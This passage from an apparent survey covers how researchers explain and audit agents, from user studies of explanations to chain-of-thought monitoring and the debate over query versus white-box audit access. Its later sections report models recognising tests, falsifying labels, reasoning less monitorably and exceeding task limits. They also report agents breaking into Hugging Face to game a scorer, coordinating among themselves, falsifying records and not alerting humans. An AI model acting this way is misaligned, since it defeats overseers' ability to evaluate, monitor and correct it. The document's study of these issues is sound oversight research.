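Evidence from language models partly conflicts with this. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests how easily interpretability tools can find a quirk that researchers trained into a model. When the quirk was equally strong across models, the results still depended strongly on the training method and on how the researchers generated the data. Mixing the quirk into the model's broader training, as a developer might do in practice, seemed to make it harder to find than adding it afterwards, with at least one exception.

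A CoinRun agent meets buzzsaws all the time and has to avoid them, whereas a planted quirk rarely shows up. Varied training encourages a network to represent common objects clearly, but it can also leave a rare habit hidden among many unrelated ones. The quirk could therefore be harder to find after varied training, even if the network's main features are easier to name.

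## Tests of whether people understand the result

An accurate description of a policy may not help people, so researchers test explanations by showing them to people and then setting a task that requires some understanding of the agent. Such tests are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

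### What to ask people to do

In most studies, people predict the agent's next action. In *ReShap* (2026), participants receive a readable policy and a scene from an Atari game, and work out by hand what the agent would do. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers point out that these predictions are easy to check, but that some actions are easy to guess. An agent may also take thousands of actions to complete a task, so someone who can predict one of them may not know what it will do over the rest of the task. *CausalXRL* (2026) therefore tests people on a longer stretch of play. Participants choose the agent's plan in a strategy game from eight options, so a random guess would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

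Researchers can also ask people to choose the better of two agents or to find a flaw in one. Another aim is calibrated trust, which means trust that matches the agent's performance. Suppose a warehouse robot completes 95 per cent of its deliveries on a dry floor and 40 per cent on a wet one. A supervisor with calibrated trust lets it work alone when the floor is dry and takes over when it is wet. An explanation that made the supervisor trust the robot more on both floors would do harm. In *ReShap*, participants watch clips of agents and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale, but these ratings measure calibration only if researchers compare them with the agents' performance.

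Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers often ask participants how clear or satisfying an explanation was and treat high ratings as success. Ratings can help predict whether people will use an explanation, but someone can be satisfied with one that taught them nothing. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend testing a group that receives no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing.

### Guessing an agent's goal

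Towers and colleagues compared people's opinions of explanations with how well those people identified an agent's goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four reward functions, one each for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They recruited 100 people online. Each question showed one moment of play with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Every participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

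| Explanation | Correct goals (%) | Ease, out of 5 | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants did little better than that with the sentence, although they thought they understood it almost as well as the video. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings but did second best with it.

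The saliency maps seem to have misled people, since the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal may differ from the parts the network uses.

Some of the better scores are also less impressive than they look. The reward forecast scored well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent's forecast included negative rewards. When given the sentence, people identified the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36 per cent of all the agents, so they would have scored about 36 per cent on it even if the sentence had been uninformative.

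The video did best, but it mostly shows the agent playing. The study had no group that watched ordinary play, so it does not show whether choosing a similar situation helped. Participants also had only four goals to choose from. An inspector in practice would have no such list, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any goal.

The same saliency method had done better in an earlier test. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that its maps were easier for people to interpret than existing ones, based partly on a study in which people used them to solve chess puzzles. Highlighting the important pieces can help a player find a strong chess move, but a similar map of Ms. Pac-Man may not show what the agent is trying to achieve.

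### Summaries made of important moments

Watching an agent for hours is a slow way to learn about it, because little happens most of the time. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a program that picks out short clips, as a sports editor does. It scores the importance of each state s by the gap between the agent's best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER uses the same gap to weight its training examples when the agent always takes the action with the highest value. The table gives invented values for three moments in Ms. Pac-Man.

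| Moment | Q(left) | Q(up) | Q(right) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 510 | 508 | 505 | 5 |
| Ghost close by on the right | 480 | 470 | 40 | 440 |
| Ghost close by, but the agent has not learned to avoid it | 495 | 498 | 500 | 5 |

The program would choose the second moment and skip the other two. In the experiments, it ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, including ten states after each important moment. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so the clips do not all show the same kind of escape.

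Participants watched summaries of Ms. Pac-Man agents that differed in ability and chose one to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the start of the agent's play. Summaries with more varied clips improved their choices further.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the formula. It relies on the agent's own estimates, so it can leave out a dangerous moment that those estimates fail to identify as dangerous, which a tester would want to see. An observer also needs the Q-values, which the owner of a private policy may not release. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that act alike at the important moments may have similar summaries even if one is much better overall.

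Viewers also have to guess what the agent does in situations the clips leave out. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites evidence that people can learn to anticipate an agent if they see enough examples, but never fully anticipate some kinds of behaviour.

### Replacing the clips with text

A written summary can describe a pattern that viewers would otherwise have to notice. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of each agent's play into text and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo summarise the agent's behaviour. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people. The three agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One saw everything in front of it, another saw only nearby squares, and the third acted at random.

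After watching a longer video of an agent, 75.5 per cent of participants preferred the text summary to the clips. But when they had to match a summary to one of three new videos, accuracy did not differ significantly between the text and the clips for any of the agents. For the short-sighted agent, readers of the text were still significantly more confident than viewers of the clips.

One participant praised the text because it explained why the agent turned at odd places. But the language model had access only to descriptions of what the agent saw and did, not to the agent's network, so any reasons it gave were guesses. Admoni and colleagues also asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to check the summaries. The students supported most of the points, but none agreed that one agent "frequently checks for walls".

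### Reward bars and saliency maps

An agent's Q-value does not show why it prefers an action. Reward decomposition splits the value into parts, one for each type of reward, which a program can draw as bars. Suppose attacking an enemy fort has a value of 70 (120 for destroying the fort and −50 for expected harm to friends), while attacking a tank has a value of 55 (60 and −5). The agent attacks the fort, and the bars show that it does so despite expecting more harm to its friends. Developers have to train the agent with separate reward types from the start, so an outsider cannot simply add the bars to a finished policy.

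Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people who had never taken a course on AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple war game and predicted its target at each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did. Some also saw reward bars, some saw saliency maps, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all participants wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions.

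When researchers scored the descriptions, the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the control group. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also did significantly better than people who saw none. The effect of the maps was weaker and could more easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped a few people find a flaw. The agent often predicted harm to its friends when attacking an enemy, although it seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative. During training, it had sometimes attacked them at random while exploring, and its value estimates still included that risk. Eight of the about 60 participants who saw the bars pointed out this flaw, and no one else did.

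The predictions were less encouraging, as no group improved over the 14 decisions and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next. On three decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, while people in the control group relied on simple rules, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

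Showing people more can improve their written descriptions but do little for their predictions, so a study's conclusion can depend on which of the two it measures. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found a similar difference between tasks. Participants could match saliency maps to the right game scenes fairly well, but the maps helped them predict a Pac-Man agent's behaviour no more than plain screenshots did.

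Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested whether saliency maps work better when people see them on well-chosen clips. Participants watched clips of Pac-Man agents, with or without maps. The clips were either random or showed important moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants then described the agents' strategies and compared their performance. Those who saw the important moments did better on both tasks. Adding saliency maps helped participants identify some aspects of a strategy but in most cases made no significant difference. These results fit Atrey and colleagues' finding that saliency maps can suggest false explanations.

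Explanations can improve predictions if they supply information that people lack. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant used two kinds of explanation, in varying order, to answer questions about a team of agents. They predicted the team's behaviour better with a new method than with an older one that described each agent separately and left out how the agents affect one another. According to the paper, the new explanations probably helped because they show which features of the team's behaviour are certain and which are not.

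### Checking a formal specification

Some engineers hope that if they specify precisely what an agent must do, they won't need to explain its network. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can check such specifications. They gave 62 people sets of rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules used signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "stay away from the opponent until you have the flag". Participants judged whether an agent following the rules would stay safe and complete its task.

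On average, participants judged the specifications correctly 45 per cent of the time. They tended to accept the specifications they were given, so they did better on valid ones than on faulty ones. This is a serious problem for inspectors, whose main job is to catch faults. Participants who knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

Each rule may be easy to read, but the reader has to imagine every run the rules allow. One bad run makes the specification faulty, and a person may never think of it. A computer can search for such a run, as Bastani and colleagues' program did when it found how their Pong decision tree could lose.

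### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Most studies use games that anyone can learn in minutes. Lisa Schut and colleagues instead tried to teach chess grandmasters something new from AlphaZero's network. They recorded the network's internal activations along a continuation that AlphaZero preferred in its search and along weaker ones it considered. They then looked for a short list of weights that gave the positions in the preferred continuation higher scores. They treated each list as a possible concept, even if nobody had a name for it.

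"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" kept only AlphaZero chess concepts that passed two filters. First, training another network on example positions had to help it solve new positions with the same concept, which showed that the concept was teachable. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that people did not already know it.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

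All four grandmasters did better after studying AlphaZero's moves, which is encouraging because they had to apply what they had learned to positions they had not seen. But if each player were equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. Without a comparison group, the improvement could also come from easier puzzles or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. And since the grandmasters saw moves rather than a description of the concept, their better scores do not show that they learned the same idea that the network uses. Less experienced players might learn nothing from the same positions.

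### A language model in place of the reader

Studies with people are slow and expensive, especially when participants have to read computer programs. Running time and program size are easier to measure, but they don't show whether a reader can understand the program. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models as the readers. One model explains a program in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild the program from that explanation alone. A third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, since the first model could otherwise just restate the code. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts.

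To test the score, Bashir and colleagues took programs for playing a strategy game and made them harder to read by adding lines that did nothing. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

| Programs | Original (%) | Some useless lines (%) | More useless lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by a computer search | 94.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| 10 written by people | 98 | 92 | 85 |

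The researchers correctly predicted that the scores would fall as they added useless lines. A different program picked at random from the first group chose the same action as the original 73.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the largest number of useless lines, the explanation led to a program that matched the original no better than a random one did.

This shows that the score responds to clutter, but Bashir and colleagues did not compare it with how well people understood the same programs. They still regard user studies as the best test. A language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner does, or less about an unusual programming language than its users do. Bashir and colleagues also warn developers against training programs to maximise the score, because the language models might then find ways to pass on the code without explaining it.

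The rebuilt program can also behave like the original while following a different rule. In one example, the original gave top priority to training workers, but the rebuilt program gave it a lower priority. The two still behaved alike because the player trains workers at the start of a game, when nothing else could use the resources.

### When a false explanation passes the test

People can also make correct predictions from a false explanation. Someone who studied Kohler and colleagues' maize program, for example, could predict every dose in an ordinary season but would wrongly think the expert checks nitrogen levels instead of counting days. A researcher would have to ask about an unusual case, such as a nitrogen level that does not fit the planting date, and compare the answer with what the expert does to expose the mistake.

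*XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgement can reward explanations for being persuasive, since people tend to favour simple ones. It therefore proposes measuring properties such as fidelity without human participants. A fidelity test would catch even a persuasive explanation if it predicted the wrong actions in the states tested. But a decision tree with thousands of nodes could score well on fidelity even if nobody could follow it, so researchers would still need to test whether people understand it.

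## Deployed agents whose policies are private

Most of the agents in the studies so far belonged to the researchers, who could look inside them at any time. Many of the agents people now use at work are language models that write code, search the web and operate other software. Developers usually keep the weights of the most advanced ones secret, so these models' policies are private as well as complex.

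### Context in, next token out

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence so far, called the context, is the agent's observation and memory. Each new token is an action, and the model is the policy π.

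An agent that uses tools also writes commands in a set format, such as a request to open a file. Software outside the model carries out each command, or tool call, and adds the result to the context. An observer can treat a whole tool call as one action, whose probability is a product:

P(call | context) = ∏ᵢ π(tokenᵢ | context, earlier tokens of the call)

If a call has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the probability of that exact call is about 0.82. In the remaining cases, the agent may make the same request in different words or take a different action.

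Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text. They then give it tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and reward successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to produce the token sequences in those attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to write a long "chain of thought" before they answer.

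The developer of a deployed agent usually adds hidden instructions to the model's context and may filter its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can only send queries cannot study those filters separately. If the agent refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model's weights, the instructions or a filter, and an update to any of them could change the result.

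Some developers publish their models' weights. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters, roughly 600,000 times as many as the Seaquest network described earlier. Anyone can download it, measure its activations and train it further. Its policy is therefore not private, but it is still far too complex to read.

Open models can help outsiders study private ones. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used inputs found by searching with an open model's gradients. An outsider can therefore find some flaws in a private policy without seeing it, if an open model shares those flaws.

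### Why queries may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors cannot try every input and must guess which ones matter. The audit's result then depends on those guesses. An agent may pass a simple test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can train the agent to pass it without fixing the cause.

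Queries are also a poor way to judge repairs. An auditor who finds a harmful answer can suggest training the model on that example, but this may suppress the answer without removing the ability behind it. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor with access to the weights can test for this before release by training the model in the same way, but one who can only send queries sees just the model's present behaviour and may not learn how easily it could be changed.

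Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to search for failures, and they can also alter the model's internal activations directly, which researchers call a latent-space attack. Casper and colleagues think that a model which withstands such attacks deserves more confidence, because some failures are easier to trigger by altering activations than by choosing inputs. Failing such an attack is weaker evidence against a model, because the activation pattern that caused the failure may be one that no real input produces.

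They give another example involving sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With only query access, the auditor can do no more than compare example answers. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a probe to detect which political view the user has expressed. If no probe could do this, the model would have no internal basis for treating the two groups differently.

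The logic is sound, but the test will seldom give such a clear result. A model that can discuss politics probably represents what a user has said about politics, whether or not the model panders to anyone. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it might be there in a form the probe cannot detect.

Auditors can also use development records to decide what to test. If the records show that the developer paid an unrepresentative group of people to rate answers, the auditor knows which social biases to test for. If they show that the developer has already tested the model for one kind of failure, the auditor can focus on another. Records also show who made which decision and what they knew. Casper and colleagues argue that developers who have to document their choices will take fewer risks, but they give no measurements of this effect.

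Industry has resisted some of these demands. Casper and colleagues quote a 2021 submission in which Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point, since the source code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned, but the weights and training records reveal more.

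### Why an audit might start with queries

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that query access is the minimum every auditor should have, and that it has advantages over other kinds of access. Query access keeps the developer's algorithms and data private. The same test works on any system, even after the developer changes the training method. Testing this way also costs less than the alternatives, so auditors can repeat it often, and they can run tests before release on situations that have not yet arisen.

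According to the paper, an agent's behavior in a test is also harder to dispute than findings from its training data. Nobody can deny that an agent deleted a file during a test, but a developer can respond to an auditor who finds biased training examples by saying they had no effect on the finished model.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test in which the starting hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption. For example, a rule might allow an agent to take a forbidden action in no more than 1 per cent of tasks. An auditor runs 500 tasks and accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption. The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof.

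| Forbidden actions in 500 tasks | The auditor must prove a breach | The developer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | passes | passes |
| 2 to 9 | passes | fails |
| 10 or more | fails | fails |

An agent with five forbidden actions, or exactly 1 per cent, passes under one presumption and fails under the other. More tests would narrow the range covered by the middle row. Cen and Alur suggest using the same reasoning to decide how much more access an auditor needs.

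This calculation assumes that the 500 tasks resemble the agent's real work and that the agent behaves the same way when it is being tested. The second assumption is now doubtful. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. At the model's highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning contained references to being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

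Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and may not give an injured person enough evidence for a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues would agree with nearly all of this. The two papers differ mainly on how often auditors should go beyond queries. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. That argument is reasonable for a routine check of hiring software, but weaker for a handful of very capable agents, each of which could justify its own investigation.

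### Safeguards for secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A competitor could use leaked weights to copy years of work, and a criminal could train away the model's refusals. Training data may contain private information. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards that would allow deeper audits while the developer keeps control of the model.

The technical option is "de facto" white-box access, through an interface to the developer's own computers. In one version, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the developer to run on the real ones. But an interface can reveal more than its designers intend. If it shows that an activation is 0.2 and that a weight multiplied by that activation is 0.6, the weight must be 3, and enough answers of this kind would let someone rebuild the network. Casper and colleagues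 therefore want a procedure in which developers can object to a request and someone else settles the dispute. They regard designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open problem.

The physical option is to bring auditors to a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The legal option is to use rules like those in financial auditing, where contracts set penalties for breaching confidentiality and US law restricts conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies constantly recruit one another's researchers, so an employee who changes jobs may be a greater risk to trade secrets than an auditor.

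These arrangements would protect secrets reasonably well but do less to protect an auditor's independence, because a company that controls the room or the interface can also decide who gets access, for how long, and what they may publish.

### Written reasoning

Unlike the agents in earlier sections, a language model may write out several pages of reasoning in ordinary language before it acts. This text is evidence about the policy, and it affects the action because it becomes part of the context for every later token. It reveals only part of the policy, though, because much of the computation behind each token happens inside the network and is never written out.

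The developer decides who sees a model's reasoning. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing but could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. An outside auditor can therefore be free to send any queries it likes and still lack the reasoning that would help explain the answers.

To test how informative a model's reasoning is, OpenAI gives the model a task and asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. Some tests change the situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took, or whether it cheated. OpenAI checks the monitor's answers against the known facts. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that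 flags everything gets zero.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions, which is good evidence that the text carries information. They also generally did better when the reasoning was longer. But Astra's reasoning was less useful to them than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because it was shorter and more often left out or weakened the relevant evidence. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor. Monitors that saw only actions did better, though OpenAI attributes part of this improvement to flaws in the tests.

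In one of the tests, on health questions, a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the change. Someone who read only the reasoning would have accepted a wrong explanation. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence of the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

OpenAI also measures how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to disguise it. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning, which leaves less for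 a monitor to read.

Even accurate reasoning may not let a reader predict what the agent will do. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and examined a group of runs in which it was especially likely to go beyond its task. In all of these runs, Astra considered the task's limits in its reasoning, and it often crossed them anyway. Changing the instructions had a much clearer effect. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute does not yet know how far Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated affected these results.

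### What the decline in Astra means

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, acknowledged that the model's monitorability (how well monitors can detect its misbehaviour) had fallen. The company said that the findings came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. The first point is fair for the evasion results, but OpenAI's system card also reports less informative reasoning in ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything. The lower rate of rule-breaking is encouraging, but auditors need a way to check a model's good behaviour that does not depend on the model failing to recognise the test.

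The causes are uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. It also reports that control over the reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and that this increase correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. If that link is causal, greater capability alone could make models harder to monitor.

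Astra's design worried some outside experts for a different reason. It uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers several times so they can do more work before writing the next token. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause the increase in control. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

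Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had already helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes. OpenAI is now also investigating monitors that read a model's activations instead of its words. These would need access to the inside of the network, so an auditor who relied on them would depend even more on the developer's cooperation.

### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face incident

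In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI.

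The agents' task was to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved success. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

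The investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and received it several times.

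For the main model, the investigators could therefore read what each agent wrote before it acted, but they could not put the agent back in the same situation with one thing changed.

### How far the records explain the motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to calculate the flags without exploiting the software, but they had inferred from a paper about the benchmark that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Someone who knew the real scoring rule but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain the attack.

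Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each of the 100 could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
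| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to identify a main motive, so the investigators relied on a second classification. In it, about 60 per cent of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. The exact ranking is therefore much less certain than the agents' interest in the scorer, for which the evidence is strong. That interest appears in nearly every transcript and fits the projects the agents organised on the message board.

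The reasoning also shows that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

It is harder to establish whether such sentences reveal why an agent acted. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If so, their statements about a scorer would give at most part of the explanation. An experimenter could test this by replaying an agent's context with the scorer's rules stated correctly, or without the other agents' requests, and checking whether the agent still joined. The investigators could not do this because they had no access to the main model. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol,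 the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents, but they used it to analyse the transcripts instead.

Wijk and colleagues had little choice but to use AI analysts, because most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 25 years to finish all 1,300. The AI analysts made errors that took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

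The investigators estimate that their records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but a more successful falsification would have been harder to detect. The investigators do not know why many of the most important agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, or whether those agents' plans for cheating would have worked.

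### Who sets the terms

By agreement, the researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had previously argued that an independent investigation should cover these points. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

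OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report except its general scope and terms. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also admit that when making judgement calls, they considered the risk that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

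OpenAI was generous by the standards of the industry, and Wijk and colleagues praise it for sharing so much so early. But an investigation by invitation covers only what the company agrees to. Some developers have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This could give outsiders much better access, but they would have no legal right to it if the company withdrew it.

Some laws require yearly independent audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists New York City's law on automated hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines. Neither was written with tool-using agents in mind. The EU's AI Act will require checks on systems for high-risk uses before they go on sale, but lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

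The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models are more relevant to commercial agents. The European Commission has been able to use them since August 2026. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

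On paper, the Commission can therefore demand more than the query access that Cen and Alur regard as the minimum. Only the Commission has this power, so a customer, or a company that an agent has attacked, cannot use it directly. The power may also not extend to some of the agents that matter most, because the Act mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.
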